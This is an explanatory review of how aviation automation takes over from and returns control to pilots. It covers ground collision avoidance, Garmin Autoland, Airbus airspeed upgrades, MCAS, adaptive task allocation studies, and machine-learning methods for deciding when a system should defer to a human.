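*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) tested NASA's version of the system for the FAA. The system prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. It was also checked against the recorded tracks of over 8,000 real flights, none of which needed saving, and it would have taken control at least once on more than 30% of them. Most of these unneeded takeovers would have happened near airports, where the system treated practice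 landings as impending crashes.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few needless activations in 61 hours of flight with a related version. But Hook and colleagues used some 3,000 hours of ordinary flying, including student pilots' circuits, so their result is a better guide to what owners would experience. It also shows why a high protection rate is not enough, since a pilot whom the system interrupts on one flight in three will probably disable it.

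LeClair and colleagues suggest suppressing the system strongly near runways, for example by keeping it inactive when the landing gear is down. That would remove many false activations, but also some protection. Eastern 401 was the sort of crash Auto GCAS is meant to prevent, but the aircraft's gear was down, so a system with the landing gear rule would not have acted.

To judge whether such a system is worth having, LeClair and colleagues borrow a measure from systems that prevent mid-air collisions:

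*Risk ratio = (collisions outside the system's design + collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) ÷ collisions that would happen without it*

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system and 15 with it: ten that the system wasn't designed to prevent, four that it should have prevented but didn't, and one that it caused. The ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is 0.15, and any ratio below 1 is an improvement. A system with a low ratio can still cause deaths, so LeClair and colleagues want those to be rarer than failed rescues. They propose that errors creating a risk of collision should occur at most once in 10,000 flight hours near airports and once in 100,000 in cruise.

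The limit near airports is loose. The FAA puts the historical rate of fatal accidents in poor visibility at about one per 10,000 flight hours for light single-engine aircraft. If every permitted error ended in a crash, the system could cause accidents at about the same rate, so the proposal is acceptable only if pilots catch most of the errors.

Airliners do not have Auto GCAS. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today in 2018 that they had no plans to add it in the near future, although a test pilot who had worked on the fighter version expected airliners to get it before long. Auto GCAS would not have saved Air France 447, because it needs an aircraft that responds normally to the controls. LeClair and colleagues do not require it to recover an aircraft that has stalled or spun.

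### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands a light aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger or pilot can start it with a button, and it can start automatically if it detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses a runway based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length, and steers around terrain on the way. It broadcasts its planned actions to air traffic control in a synthetic voice and uses the cockpit screens to show passengers what is happening. After landing, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. A pilot who has recovered can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button.

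Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019, and King Air Magazine reports that more than 1,700 aircraft now have it. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* describes its first documented use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, and Autoland later landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

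The first reports said that the pilot had been incapacitated, but the operator corrected this, according to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025). Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. The automation engaged by itself, and they left it on. Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* says that after some initial confusion they chose to monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) adds that the aircraft was flown to Oklahoma City the next day, at only 11,000 feet.

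The event showed that the automatic landing works outside tests, although nobody on board needed rescuing in the way its designers intended. It is still useful evidence about handbacks because it reversed the usual arrangement. The pilots had a sudden emergency with several things to diagnose, but the automation kept flying the aircraft while they decided what to do, and would have landed it even if they had been too shocked to decide anything.

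### Automatic descent and collision avoidance

Before Autoland took over the King Air, Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode had already activated when the cabin lost pressure, to bring the aircraft down to thicker air. Such a system is easy to justify because lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices it. Descending is also almost always the right response, with the main exception being when there is high ground below.

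Pilots have more time to respond to an impending collision with another aircraft. An airliner's traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells them to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Crews traditionally disconnect the autopilot and follow the instruction by hand, so the alert causes a handback at a stressful moment. Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre instead, while the pilots watch and can still disconnect it.

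### Keeping the autopilot on after losing airspeed

In the first seconds of the emergency, Air France 447 needed an autopilot that could work without the Pitot probes for about a minute, rather than a rescue system. Airbus now offers this as an upgrade for the A320, A330 and A380 families, using a backup speed that does not depend on the probes. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes what happens as the air data fail and gives a lower risk of startling the crew as one reason for the change.

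| Speed data still available | Autopilot, flight director and autothrust before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| One air-data unit | Lost | Available, but no automatic landing |
| Only the calculated backup speed | Lost | Available for targets the pilots select themselves, but no automatic landing |
| None | Lost | Hold level flight and heading, with thrust set for the middle of the flight envelope |

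With the upgrade, the autopilot on Air France 447 would probably have stayed engaged throughout and corrected the roll caused by the gust. The pilots would still have had to diagnose a fault, but without also having to learn how the sidestick behaved under a new control law.

The backup speed is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display strikes through the last digit to remind pilots of this. A 15-knot error would use up more than a third of the 40-knot margin before the stall warning in cruise. An earlier Airbus backup, which FlightGlobal described in 2006, gave pilots only coloured bands and the instruction to "fly the green". Pilots could use it only below 25,000 feet, 10,000 feet lower than Air France 447 was cruising.

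Other parts of the upgrade apply if the autopilot disconnects anyway. In alternate law with the flaps retracted, the computers now limit how far the pilot can raise the nose. A red "STALL" message accompanies the spoken warning, as the BEA wanted. An expanded ECAM procedure shows the state of each speed source and helps the crew choose a good one. The Paris appeal court faulted Airbus for not providing something similar.

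According to Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025), the newer A350 can also derive airspeed from sensors in its engines, which are less vulnerable to debris than Pitot probes. Boeing's 787 calculates a substitute speed from angle of attack and inertial data. wfpalmer (2018), a contributor to a pilots' forum, writes that the A350's autopilot also stays engaged well outside the normal flight envelope and tries to fly back into it, even from 120 degrees of bank.

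There is little evidence from service that the upgrade works. Airbus counts about one significant upset every two years across its fleet, so it could take decades to gather enough accident statistics to show an effect. Most reported losses of the autopilot and autothrust come from a failure or reset of the flight management computer, which stores the route, rather than from airspeed problems. Airbus has changed its systems so that the autopilot and autothrust stay engaged through those failures and resets as well.

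Crews may switch off automation that is still working, as the crew of the Air France A350 did after the bird strike. That crew may have been right to distrust it. But the memory procedure for unreliable airspeed also begins with switching off the automation, so crews have learned to create the handback that the new design avoids. Airlines will get less from the upgrade unless they also retrain pilots to leave the autopilot on.

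### When the machine is wrong

A system that takes control can also cause a crash. The best-known example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that trimmed the nose down when it calculated that the angle of attack was too high. A false reading from a single sensor activated it on each of two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. When the pilots countered it, it trimmed the nose down again, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. LeClair and colleagues conclude from these accidents that designers must prove that a safety system prevents crashes and also look for crashes it could cause on flights that were otherwise safe.

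MCAS met none of the criteria that matter to Auto GCAS. It acted on one source of data without checking it, intervened when the aircraft was in no danger, and did so again after the pilots had corrected it. Loganair 6780 had already shown how hard it is for pilots to recognise when automation is opposing their inputs. That crew knew their aircraft had an autopilot, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual that pilots used before the first crash.

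Icing could produce a similar error. LeClair and colleagues describe a light aircraft whose envelope protection receives a falsely low airspeed from a frozen Pitot probe and pitches the nose down to prevent a stall that is not happening. They consider this error much more likely than a dangerous command from Auto GCAS, and perhaps more severe. Ice in the Pitot probes could therefore cause automation to hand back control in one aircraft and take control in another, with bad results in both cases.

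Limiting the automation's authority reduces the harm a false command can do. In the civil design that LeClair and colleagues propose, Auto GCAS sends its commands through a separate autopilot, which moves the controls only at normal rates. A false command can still steer the aircraft the wrong way, but it cannot move the controls abruptly to their limits, so the pilot has time to press the disconnect button.

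Whether the pilot will press it depends partly on what the pilot can see. In daylight and clear air, the pilot can see that there is no mountain ahead. In cloud or at night, a pilot whose aircraft suddenly pulls up has to compare several instruments to know whether the system is saving the aircraft or endangering it. This is surprise in the full sense, and it comes when the pilot has the least time to reframe. A clear announcement of what the system is doing and why is as important here as a disconnect alarm is in a handback.

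### Choosing between pilot and machine

LeClair and colleagues propose that the machine should take over only when it is more likely to succeed than an average pilot would be in the time remaining. An F-16 diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot clearly meets this test. It is less clear whether an airliner does when it has two healthy pilots and its computer has flagged its own sensor data as unreliable.

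When Air France 447's autopilot disconnected, the pilots would have been the better choice by this test, because the computer had no usable airspeed. The thirteen earlier crews in the BEA's study all kept control after the same failure. The comparison changes if the computer has a reliable backup speed, because it can then easily hold level flight for a minute. Once the aircraft was climbing steeply and slowing, the pilots were quickly becoming less likely to respond well, and a limit on pitch would have helped more than another warning.

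The test is hard to apply in flight because a computer can calculate how many seconds remain before impact but can't determine whether the pilot is confused, asleep or about to act. Auto GCAS avoids the problem by waiting until any alert pilot would have acted, which works because a fighter can escape the ground with a hard pull at the last moment. An airliner needs far more height and time to recover, so a system that waited that long might act too late, while one that acted earlier would sometimes overrule a pilot who had the situation under control.

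The successful systems also have an easy choice of action, which helps when the system can check that the danger is real. Pulling up, descending to thicker air or holding level flight is the right response in nearly every case that triggers it. Autoland involves more decisions, but no competent pilot is trying to fly the aircraft at the same time. MCAS also had a single simple action, but that action was right only if its sensor reading was correct.

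### How control goes back to the pilot

Taking control postpones the handback, and designers still have to decide how it will happen. For civil Auto GCAS, LeClair and colleagues list three possible endings once the aircraft is clear of terrain:

- The autopilot stays engaged in an ordinary mode until the pilot disconnects it.
- The autopilot disconnects and the pilot flies.
- The system restores whatever was flying before, so a pilot who had been flying by hand gets the aircraft back.

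Each ending needs a visual and an audible signal, and a disconnection also needs some delay. The last two endings are risky after the automation has prevented a crash, because the pilot who receives control has just failed to notice terrain ahead. That pilot may be disoriented, unconscious or badly startled by the recovery itself. Leaving the autopilot engaged gives the pilot as long as necessary to recover, and an alert pilot can disconnect it by pressing a button.

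The F-16's automation returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear, by which point it is upright and moving away from the ground. This lets a pilot get on with an attack, but a pilot who has fainted from high g may still be unconscious, since fainting can last longer than the pull-up. Autoland keeps control until the aircraft has stopped on the runway, unless a pilot takes it back sooner. With the Airbus upgrade, pilots can leave the autopilot on, work out which speed reading is right, and take over when they are ready.

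## Can tasks move between pilot and machine before a crisis?

Auto GCAS and Autoland take over from the pilot once the aircraft is in trouble. Adaptive automation is meant to move work earlier and in smaller pieces, taking tasks from a pilot who is becoming overloaded and returning them when the flight is quiet, so that the pilot is busy enough to stay alert. An ordinary autopilot does the same job however busy the crew is, until a pilot or a fault disconnects it.

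The idea of moving tasks between pilot and computer goes back to an artificial intelligence project that the US Air Force sponsored at the University of Illinois in 1974. As Inagaki recounts in *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the researchers found that a pilot and a computer could each choose a sensible action and still work against each other. Designers at the time usually gave each task permanently to whichever was better at it. William Rouse, who developed the concept, asked why a task that either could do well enough should always belong to the same one. He recalled that pilots who heard the proposal in 1974 and 1975 responded with anything from caution to "outright ridicule", though he found them more positive by 1987.

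In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) argued for moving tasks back and forth between pilot and machine. They argued that fixed automation can leave pilots watching a system they no longer follow closely and cannot easily take over from. Moving tasks might avoid this problem while keeping the benefits of automation, but they admitted that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated this in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit.

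### Who moves the task?

The machine reallocates tasks in an adaptive system, while the human does so in an adaptable one. Airline pilots already use adaptable automation. They usually steer and control the climb themselves at take-off, hand over one of these jobs during the climb and both in cruise, and take one or both back for the landing.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this into an approach called delegation. The pilot gives the automation a goal, a plan or a set of limits, in as much detail as time allows, much as a team captain calls a play that everyone has rehearsed. Each change should be less surprising because the pilot ordered it. On Asiana 214, however, the pilot flying had asked for most of the mode changes and still misunderstood what one of them did to the autothrottle.

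Delegation also takes attention. Rouse pointed out that a person with enough spare attention to instruct an aid could probably do the task without one. An adaptive system saves the pilot that effort, but it needs a way to determine when to act.

### What should trigger a change?

| Trigger | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Situations that somebody listed in advance | Events nobody listed, and whether this particular pilot is struggling |
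| Measured performance | Errors and slow responses | Strain that has not yet affected performance, and thought that leads to no action |
| Physiological signals | Changes in effort or alertness, even in a pilot who is only watching | The reason for the change, and sudden changes if the signal needs averaging |
| Model of the pilot | Overload that a known combination of tasks is likely to cause | Pilots and situations that differ from the model |
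| Mixture | Some cases that a single source would miss | Depends on the rule for combining the sources |

Critical events are the easiest trigger to build in. The Aegis air-defence system on warships follows a set of rules that the commander chooses beforehand. In one mode, it prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft comes within a set range, but leaves the operator to fire it. In another, it defends the ship without waiting for a person to act. The designers kept the set of rules small so that the commander could predict what the system would do.

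Inagaki suggests a civil use for the same logic. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a terrain warning by applying full thrust and climbing, but they forgot to retract the speedbrakes, and the aircraft crashed. Pilots rarely need full thrust and speedbrakes together, so an automatic rule could have retracted the speedbrakes without any information about the pilot's state of mind.

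Performance measures are more specific to the individual. The most reliable ones use a secondary task, like the spoken numbers in Chen's simulator experiment, but this adds work for someone who may already have too much. Performance also tends to fall only after help was needed. To get an earlier warning, Kaber and Riley in 1999 tried treating a decline in the secondary task as a sign that performance on the main task was about to suffer.

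Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be measured continuously, even when a pilot may not touch a control for an hour. But they are hard to interpret, because startle speeds up the heart and surprise widens the pupils. A system that relied on either signal might reassign tasks because of a single loud, harmless noise. Parasuraman and colleagues also wanted any measure to show which kind of load was excessive, because a pilot with too much to read may still cope with spoken information.

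Unlike measurements, models can predict a pilot's workload in advance. One early model, by Walden and Rouse, treats the pilot as a single clerk working through a queue of tasks, where flying the aircraft can interrupt any other task. Another predicts that two tasks will interfere if they draw on the same mental resource, such as spatial reasoning. Brand and Schulte (2021) built a simulator assistant for military helicopter crews who also direct uncrewed aircraft. It estimates the crew's current and upcoming workload and adjusts how much it does for them.

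Parasuraman and colleagues thought that a mix of these methods might combine their strengths. But a system that acts only when an event and a measurement agree will interfere less often and miss more cases than one that acts on either.

### Returning work while the flight is quiet

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave people work back before they needed to do it. In three 30-minute sessions, volunteers did a tracking task and managed fuel in a flight simulation while automation handled the engines. They also had to notice when the automation failed.

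Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that two ways of temporarily handing an automated engine task back to people improved monitoring. One group took over the task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then gave it back. In another group, a person took over only if their own monitoring had been poor. The first arrangement is easier to apply in practice because it follows a timetable and doesn't require measuring anyone's performance. The experiment doesn't show how often people would need to take over a task on a ten-hour flight.

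*Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation*, published later, at the end of 2025, found a similar result, although it compared fixed arrangements. In the study, 24 cadet pilots each made three flights in an A320 simulator: one fully automated, one with the autothrust off and one by hand. With the autothrust off, they were more alert and reacted faster than in the fully automated flight, and their mental workload did not rise significantly. Leaving pilots one manageable task may therefore be enough to keep them involved.

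A system that hands back a task at peak workload recreates the problem that adaptive automation is supposed to solve. Adaptive automation can also relieve a pilot only if the machine can still do the work. On Air France 447, a workload trigger would have called for more automation just as the automation lost the data it needed. Adaptive automation could, however, give pilots practice at flying by hand in cruise, which the BEA found that crews lacked. That practice would take place in an aircraft with no failures, under normal control laws, so it would cover only part of what the crew of Air France 447 faced.

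What to automate matters as well as when. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) had people control a simulated process while watching a gauge. The automation took over part of the main task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. A thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, reports thirty participants.

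People performed the main task best with a low level of automation. Intermediate levels gave them a better understanding of the situation but did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. Longer periods of automation made the main task feel less demanding and left people more attention for the gauge. The two benefits were not additive, because the level of automation that worked best overall was not the best at the longest period. Since the automation followed a schedule, the experiment did not test whether triggering it based on the operator's state would have improved the timing.

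Parasuraman (2009) and two co-authors tested such a trigger with people supervising several uncrewed vehicles. Automation that came on when a person missed too many changes on the display reduced workload and improved detection more than automation that was always on. This is some of the better evidence for adaptation itself, though supervising vehicles on a screen is very different from flying one.

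### Reading workload from the brain

In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) used brain signals to trigger automated help. Twelve students near the end of their air traffic control training wore electrode caps while they handled simulated traffic. The researchers first trained a program on each student's brain signals from three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. The students then completed two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive help available and one without.

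When the workload index passed a threshold, the machine changed the radar screen but did not take over any of the controlling. It hid aircraft that did not concern the student's sector, suppressed less important alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made collision alerts more conspicuous.

The help came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic, as intended, and the students responded faster overall when it was available. In hard traffic, their brain signals also indicated a lower workload. But the students' own workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. Four of the seven comparisons were significant, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.045, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for running seven tests. The experiment shows that a brain signal can operate the switch at roughly the right times, but it is weaker evidence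 that the switch helps.

The study by Aricò and colleagues also shows why workload measures lag. On short samples, the program distinguished easy traffic from hard only about 75% of the time, so the researchers averaged the signal over 30 seconds. If workload jumped suddenly, such an average would take 15 seconds to get halfway to its new level. That delay is acceptable when traffic builds up over several minutes, but the pilots of West Air Sweden 294 had lost almost any chance of recovery within 23 seconds of the first false reading.

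*AdaptiveCoPilot (2025)* uses a pilot's brain signals to adjust the guidance that a language model gives in a virtual cockpit. Eight licensed pilots finished their tasks faster with this system than with unchanging guidance or guidance that changed at random. The comparison with random changes suggests that matching the guidance to the pilot's state mattered, not just varying it. Because there were so few pilots, the researchers treat the figures as indicative.

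### Stopping the system from flickering

A trigger with a single threshold can switch a task back and forth between pilot and machine. Suppose a system takes over a task when a workload score passes 60 out of 100, and returns it when the score drops below 60. A pilot whose score varies between 58 and 62 would keep losing the task and getting it back. Worse, taking the task away lowers the pilot's workload, which can itself cause the system to return the task.

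Experiments suggest that switching a task between person and machine too often can harm performance. Inagaki describes an experiment where a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. Other researchers found both benefits and costs from short cycles. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people need some time to get used to handling a returned task alongside their other tasks again.

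The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and switching off, as a household thermostat does. The system might take the task when the score reaches 70 and return it only when the score falls below 50, so small fluctuations don't pass the task back and forth. A minimum time between changes has a similar effect. Both remedies slow the system's response, adding to the lag in the measurement. A designer can reduce the harm from this delay by making the system quick to take work from the pilot and slow to give it back.

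### Should the pilot have to agree?

A change the pilot did not ask for can itself be a surprise. Inagaki gives the example of a rule with two conditions that look almost alike. The pilot thinks one has been met, but the computer detects the other, and the automation does something the pilot cannot explain. Systems that adapt in more sophisticated ways are also harder to predict. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore wanted such systems to ask for the pilot's consent except in immediate danger.

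Early laboratory studies, which Inagaki summarises, disagreed on whether the person or the computer should decide when to automate. In one, people managed resources better when they chose when to automate a tracking task. In another, the computer's choice worked better when workload changed abruptly. In a third, tired people were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to. Asking for consent seems to work when the pilot has the time and energy to give it, which is also when the pilot needs help least.

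The most informative recent experiment supports getting pilots' consent before automation takes over a task. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave 24 US Army aviators four computer tasks that demand the same kinds of attention as flying. A model estimated their workload and triggered the automation. In some sessions the aviators decided whether to hand over a task, and in others the system took it without asking. The researchers also varied whether a display showed what the automation was doing and why.

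When the aviators had a choice, they understood the situation much better across the changes, relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking on it. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the explanatory display increased workload, made the aviators worse at monitoring the system and lowered their understanding of the situation. The best combination was a voluntary handover without the display, and the worst was a forced handover with it.

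Explanations take time to read, and a busy person has little to spare. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing them on demand or only in certain phases of flight. Their result counts against keeping explanations on the screen all the time, but pilots still need to know who has which task, as the accidents caused by silent withdrawal show. The experiment took place at a desk, where a mistaken handover could not endanger anyone.

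The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) compared two ways of reallocating tasks between a pilot and an assistance system, using an airliner simulator and 19 commercial pilots. A display listed the pending tasks and showed whether the pilot or the system should do each one. In one version, the pilot had to approve every change. In the other, changes took effect automatically, but the pilot could still alter the allocation by hand. DLR reported that the display could support a pilot flying alone, but in its first announcement it gave no figures and did not say which version worked better.

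Advance notice is a compromise between asking for approval and acting without it. The system announces a change, waits a few seconds and goes ahead unless the pilot objects. This is step 6 on Thomas Sheridan's widely used ten-step scale of automation. At step 5 the computer waits for approval, and at step 7 it acts and then informs the human. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared the three steps in a computer simulation of an emergency at a nuclear power plant. Step 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, while step 7 put the least load on the operator. Deciding whether to object takes some attention, so advance notice is most useful for changes that can wait.

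### Who decides when there are two seconds left?

Some decisions leave no time for advance warning, as in Inagaki's example of an engine failure during the take-off run. Before take-off, the crew work out a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should brake. Above V1, the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway, so the pilot should take off and return to land. Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge whether it is genuine, decide, and start to brake.

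Inagaki compared the expected losses when the pilot has final authority with those when the computer does. The computer acts at once but may act on a false alert. The pilot may recognise a false alert but may also hesitate. The balance between these risks shifts with speed. In an invented example, 10% of alerts are false, and the computer always acts on them. The pilot never does, but reacts too late 5% of the time.

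| Speed when the alert sounds | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of a late reaction | Expected loss if the computer decides | Expected loss if the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 1 | 1 | 10% × 1 = 0.1 | 5% × 1 = 0.05 |
| Just below V1 | 10 | 100 | 10% × 10 = 1 | 5% × 100 = 5 |

The pilot is the better choice at low speed and the computer is better near V1, even though the accuracy of each stays the same. Inagaki's own model is more detailed but leads to the same pattern. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, the choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concluded that neither should always have the final say, which contradicts the common principle that the human always should.

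The result is proven only under the model's assumptions. With more false alerts or fewer hesitations, the range of speeds at which the computer should decide would shrink or disappear. Someone would also have to estimate the rates of both for real crews, who rarely experience an engine failure at that moment.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray found in 1999 that a clearer display alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority did. An "engine failure" message means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. The display they tested also showed "Go" or "Abort", as Inagaki had proposed. The result supports his argument for transferring authority, although the display relies on the same sensors as the computer and would pass on the same false alerts.

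The transfer would also be less surprising than one based on workload, because it depends on airspeed and a number the crew calculated before the aircraft moved. Everyone can therefore know in advance when the computer will have final authority.

### What has reached the cockpit

Pilots routinely use adaptable automation, choosing throughout a flight which tasks to give the autopilot. Event-based adaptation also exists, mostly in narrow forms. On some airliners, if an engine catches fire late in the take-off run, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. Auto GCAS is a more drastic example.

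No airliner in service appears to reassign tasks according to how its pilots are coping. Stroeve (2018) wrote in *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot* that cockpit automation took no account of the crew's mental or emotional state, and the 2025 experiments took place in simulators or at desks. Researchers are still working out what to measure, and Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for that purpose in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*. In air traffic control, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) were still specifying how an assistant should delegate tasks and stay under the controller's authority in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*.

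Interest in moving tasks between pilot and machine may grow if airlines reduce the number of pilots in the cockpit. DLR designed its display for flights on which one pilot is alone at the controls for part of the cruise or for the whole flight. A pilot flying alone has no colleague to notice an overload and take over the radio or a checklist.

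## How can a learned system decide when to defer to a human?

An ordinary autopilot disconnects when a sensor check fails or a reading crosses a threshold that an engineer set. A learned system instead needs a rule that estimates how likely its next answer is to be wrong and weighs that risk against the disadvantages of passing the case to someone else. Researchers have studied such rules since the 1950s, mostly for classifying images and text. Recent rules also account for how well the human performs, but nearly all assume that the human is ready to answer.

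### Abstaining when an error is too likely

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when a model should abstain. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes the rule for a case where a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of *c*. The model should abstain when the probability that its best answer is wrong is at least *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two possible answers with *c* set at 0.2. With that setting, a camera system that judges whether a runway is clear would answer "clear" if the probability that it is clear is above 0.8, answer "blocked" if that probability is below 0.2, and abstain in between. A designer would also want to treat the two errors differently, because landing on a blocked runway is far worse than abandoning an approach to a clear one.

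Chow's rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

It can also be hard to put a price on abstaining. Selective prediction avoids this by working with two measurable quantities. If *g(x)* is 1 when the model answers case *x* and 0 when it abstains, then:

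*Coverage = E[g(x)]*, the share of cases the model answers

*Selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] ÷ coverage*, the error rate among the cases it answers

E is the average over all cases, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The table shows a hypothetical model that gets 50 of 1,000 runway images wrong and abstains on the images where it is least confident.

| Images the model answers | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
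|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 800 | 16 | 80% | 2% |
| 500 | 4 | 50% | 0.8% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which El-Yaniv and Wiener described in 2010. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), a designer can choose a point on the curve by either setting the highest acceptable risk and maximizing coverage, or setting the coverage and minimizing risk. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to set a risk limit and maximize coverage for an already trained network. Their method uses a sample of labelled cases to choose when to abstain, so that the true selective risk stays below the limit except with a small probability the designer chooses.

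Neither measure covers the cases where the model abstains. At 80% coverage, someone else has to classify 200 images, 34 of which the model would have got wrong. If a human gets 40 of the 200 wrong, the total is 56 errors, compared with 50 if the model answers everything.

### Comparing the model with a particular human

Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty for abstaining with the chance that a particular human will make a mistake. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag then found a sound way to train such a system when there are more than two possible answers (*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, 2020).

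Each training example has an input *x*, a correct answer *y* and the human's answer *m*. The system learns a classifier *h*, which gives the machine's answer, and a rejector *r*, which is 0 if the machine should answer and 1 if the human should. The loss is the error rate of the two together:

*L = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 1) ]*

The symbol 1( ) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a case adds to the loss only if whoever answers it is wrong. The best possible rule follows directly:

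*Defer if P(m = y | x) ≥ the model's highest P(y | x)*

The left side is the human's chance of being right on this input, and the right side is the chance that the model's best answer is right. If the penalty for deferring is the same for every input, this becomes Chow's rule. The human may have information that the model lacks. For example, a pilot can look out of a side window or hear a controller mention a vehicle on the runway.

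This loss is hard to minimise. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each in a direction that reduces the loss. Here, a small adjustment usually changes none of the answers, so the loss stays flat until an answer flips, then jumps. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that minimising it directly is NP-hard even in simple settings, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

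Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network scores every option and converts the scores into shares *p* that add up to 1. The surrogate loss for one example is:

*−log p(y) − 1(m = y) × log p(defer)*

Training always raises the share of the correct answer, and raises the share of "defer" only on examples where the human was right. Suppose the model's best answer has a 92% chance of being right and the human has a 97% chance. With ideal training, both figures are divided by 1.97, giving shares of 46.7% for the answer and 49.2% for deferring, so the system defers. Dividing both by the same number preserves their order, so the surrogate leads to the best rule, a property called consistency. Consistency assumes a network that can represent any function and training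 on the true averages, so a small network with limited data may still defer at the wrong times.

A simpler method is to train the classifier on its own, estimate the human's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of data where this fails. The human classifies the larger group perfectly, but it is too complicated for a simple classifier. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and fits neither. A classifier trained together with the rejector can leave the larger group to the human and learn the smaller one properly.

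A classifier trained to leave certain cases to the pilot may perform poorly on those cases. If the pilot does not respond, the system may therefore handle them worse than if it had been trained to work alone.

### Humans who tire or fall behind

In the original rule, the human's accuracy depends on the input but not on the time of day or on what the human has just been doing. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an experiment in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

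Mou and colleagues add time to the rule, so that the system compares the model's accuracy with the human's at that moment. They tested it on image labelling with simulated humans, whose accuracy followed that of real people. In the simulation of the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, the combined accuracy of human and machine rose from 90.4% under the ordinary method to 93.8%. The gain was similar when the researchers replayed that person's real answers. In simulated chest X-ray work, the system deferred more while the radiologist was fresh and less as the radiologist tired, but the researchers had exaggerated the change in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart.

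Much of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Removing all feedback on whether the human had been right lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the human's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but the system receives it only for cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the human is doing badly, it cannot detect a recovery. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a harder situation, in which humans and other experts are also sometimes unavailable.

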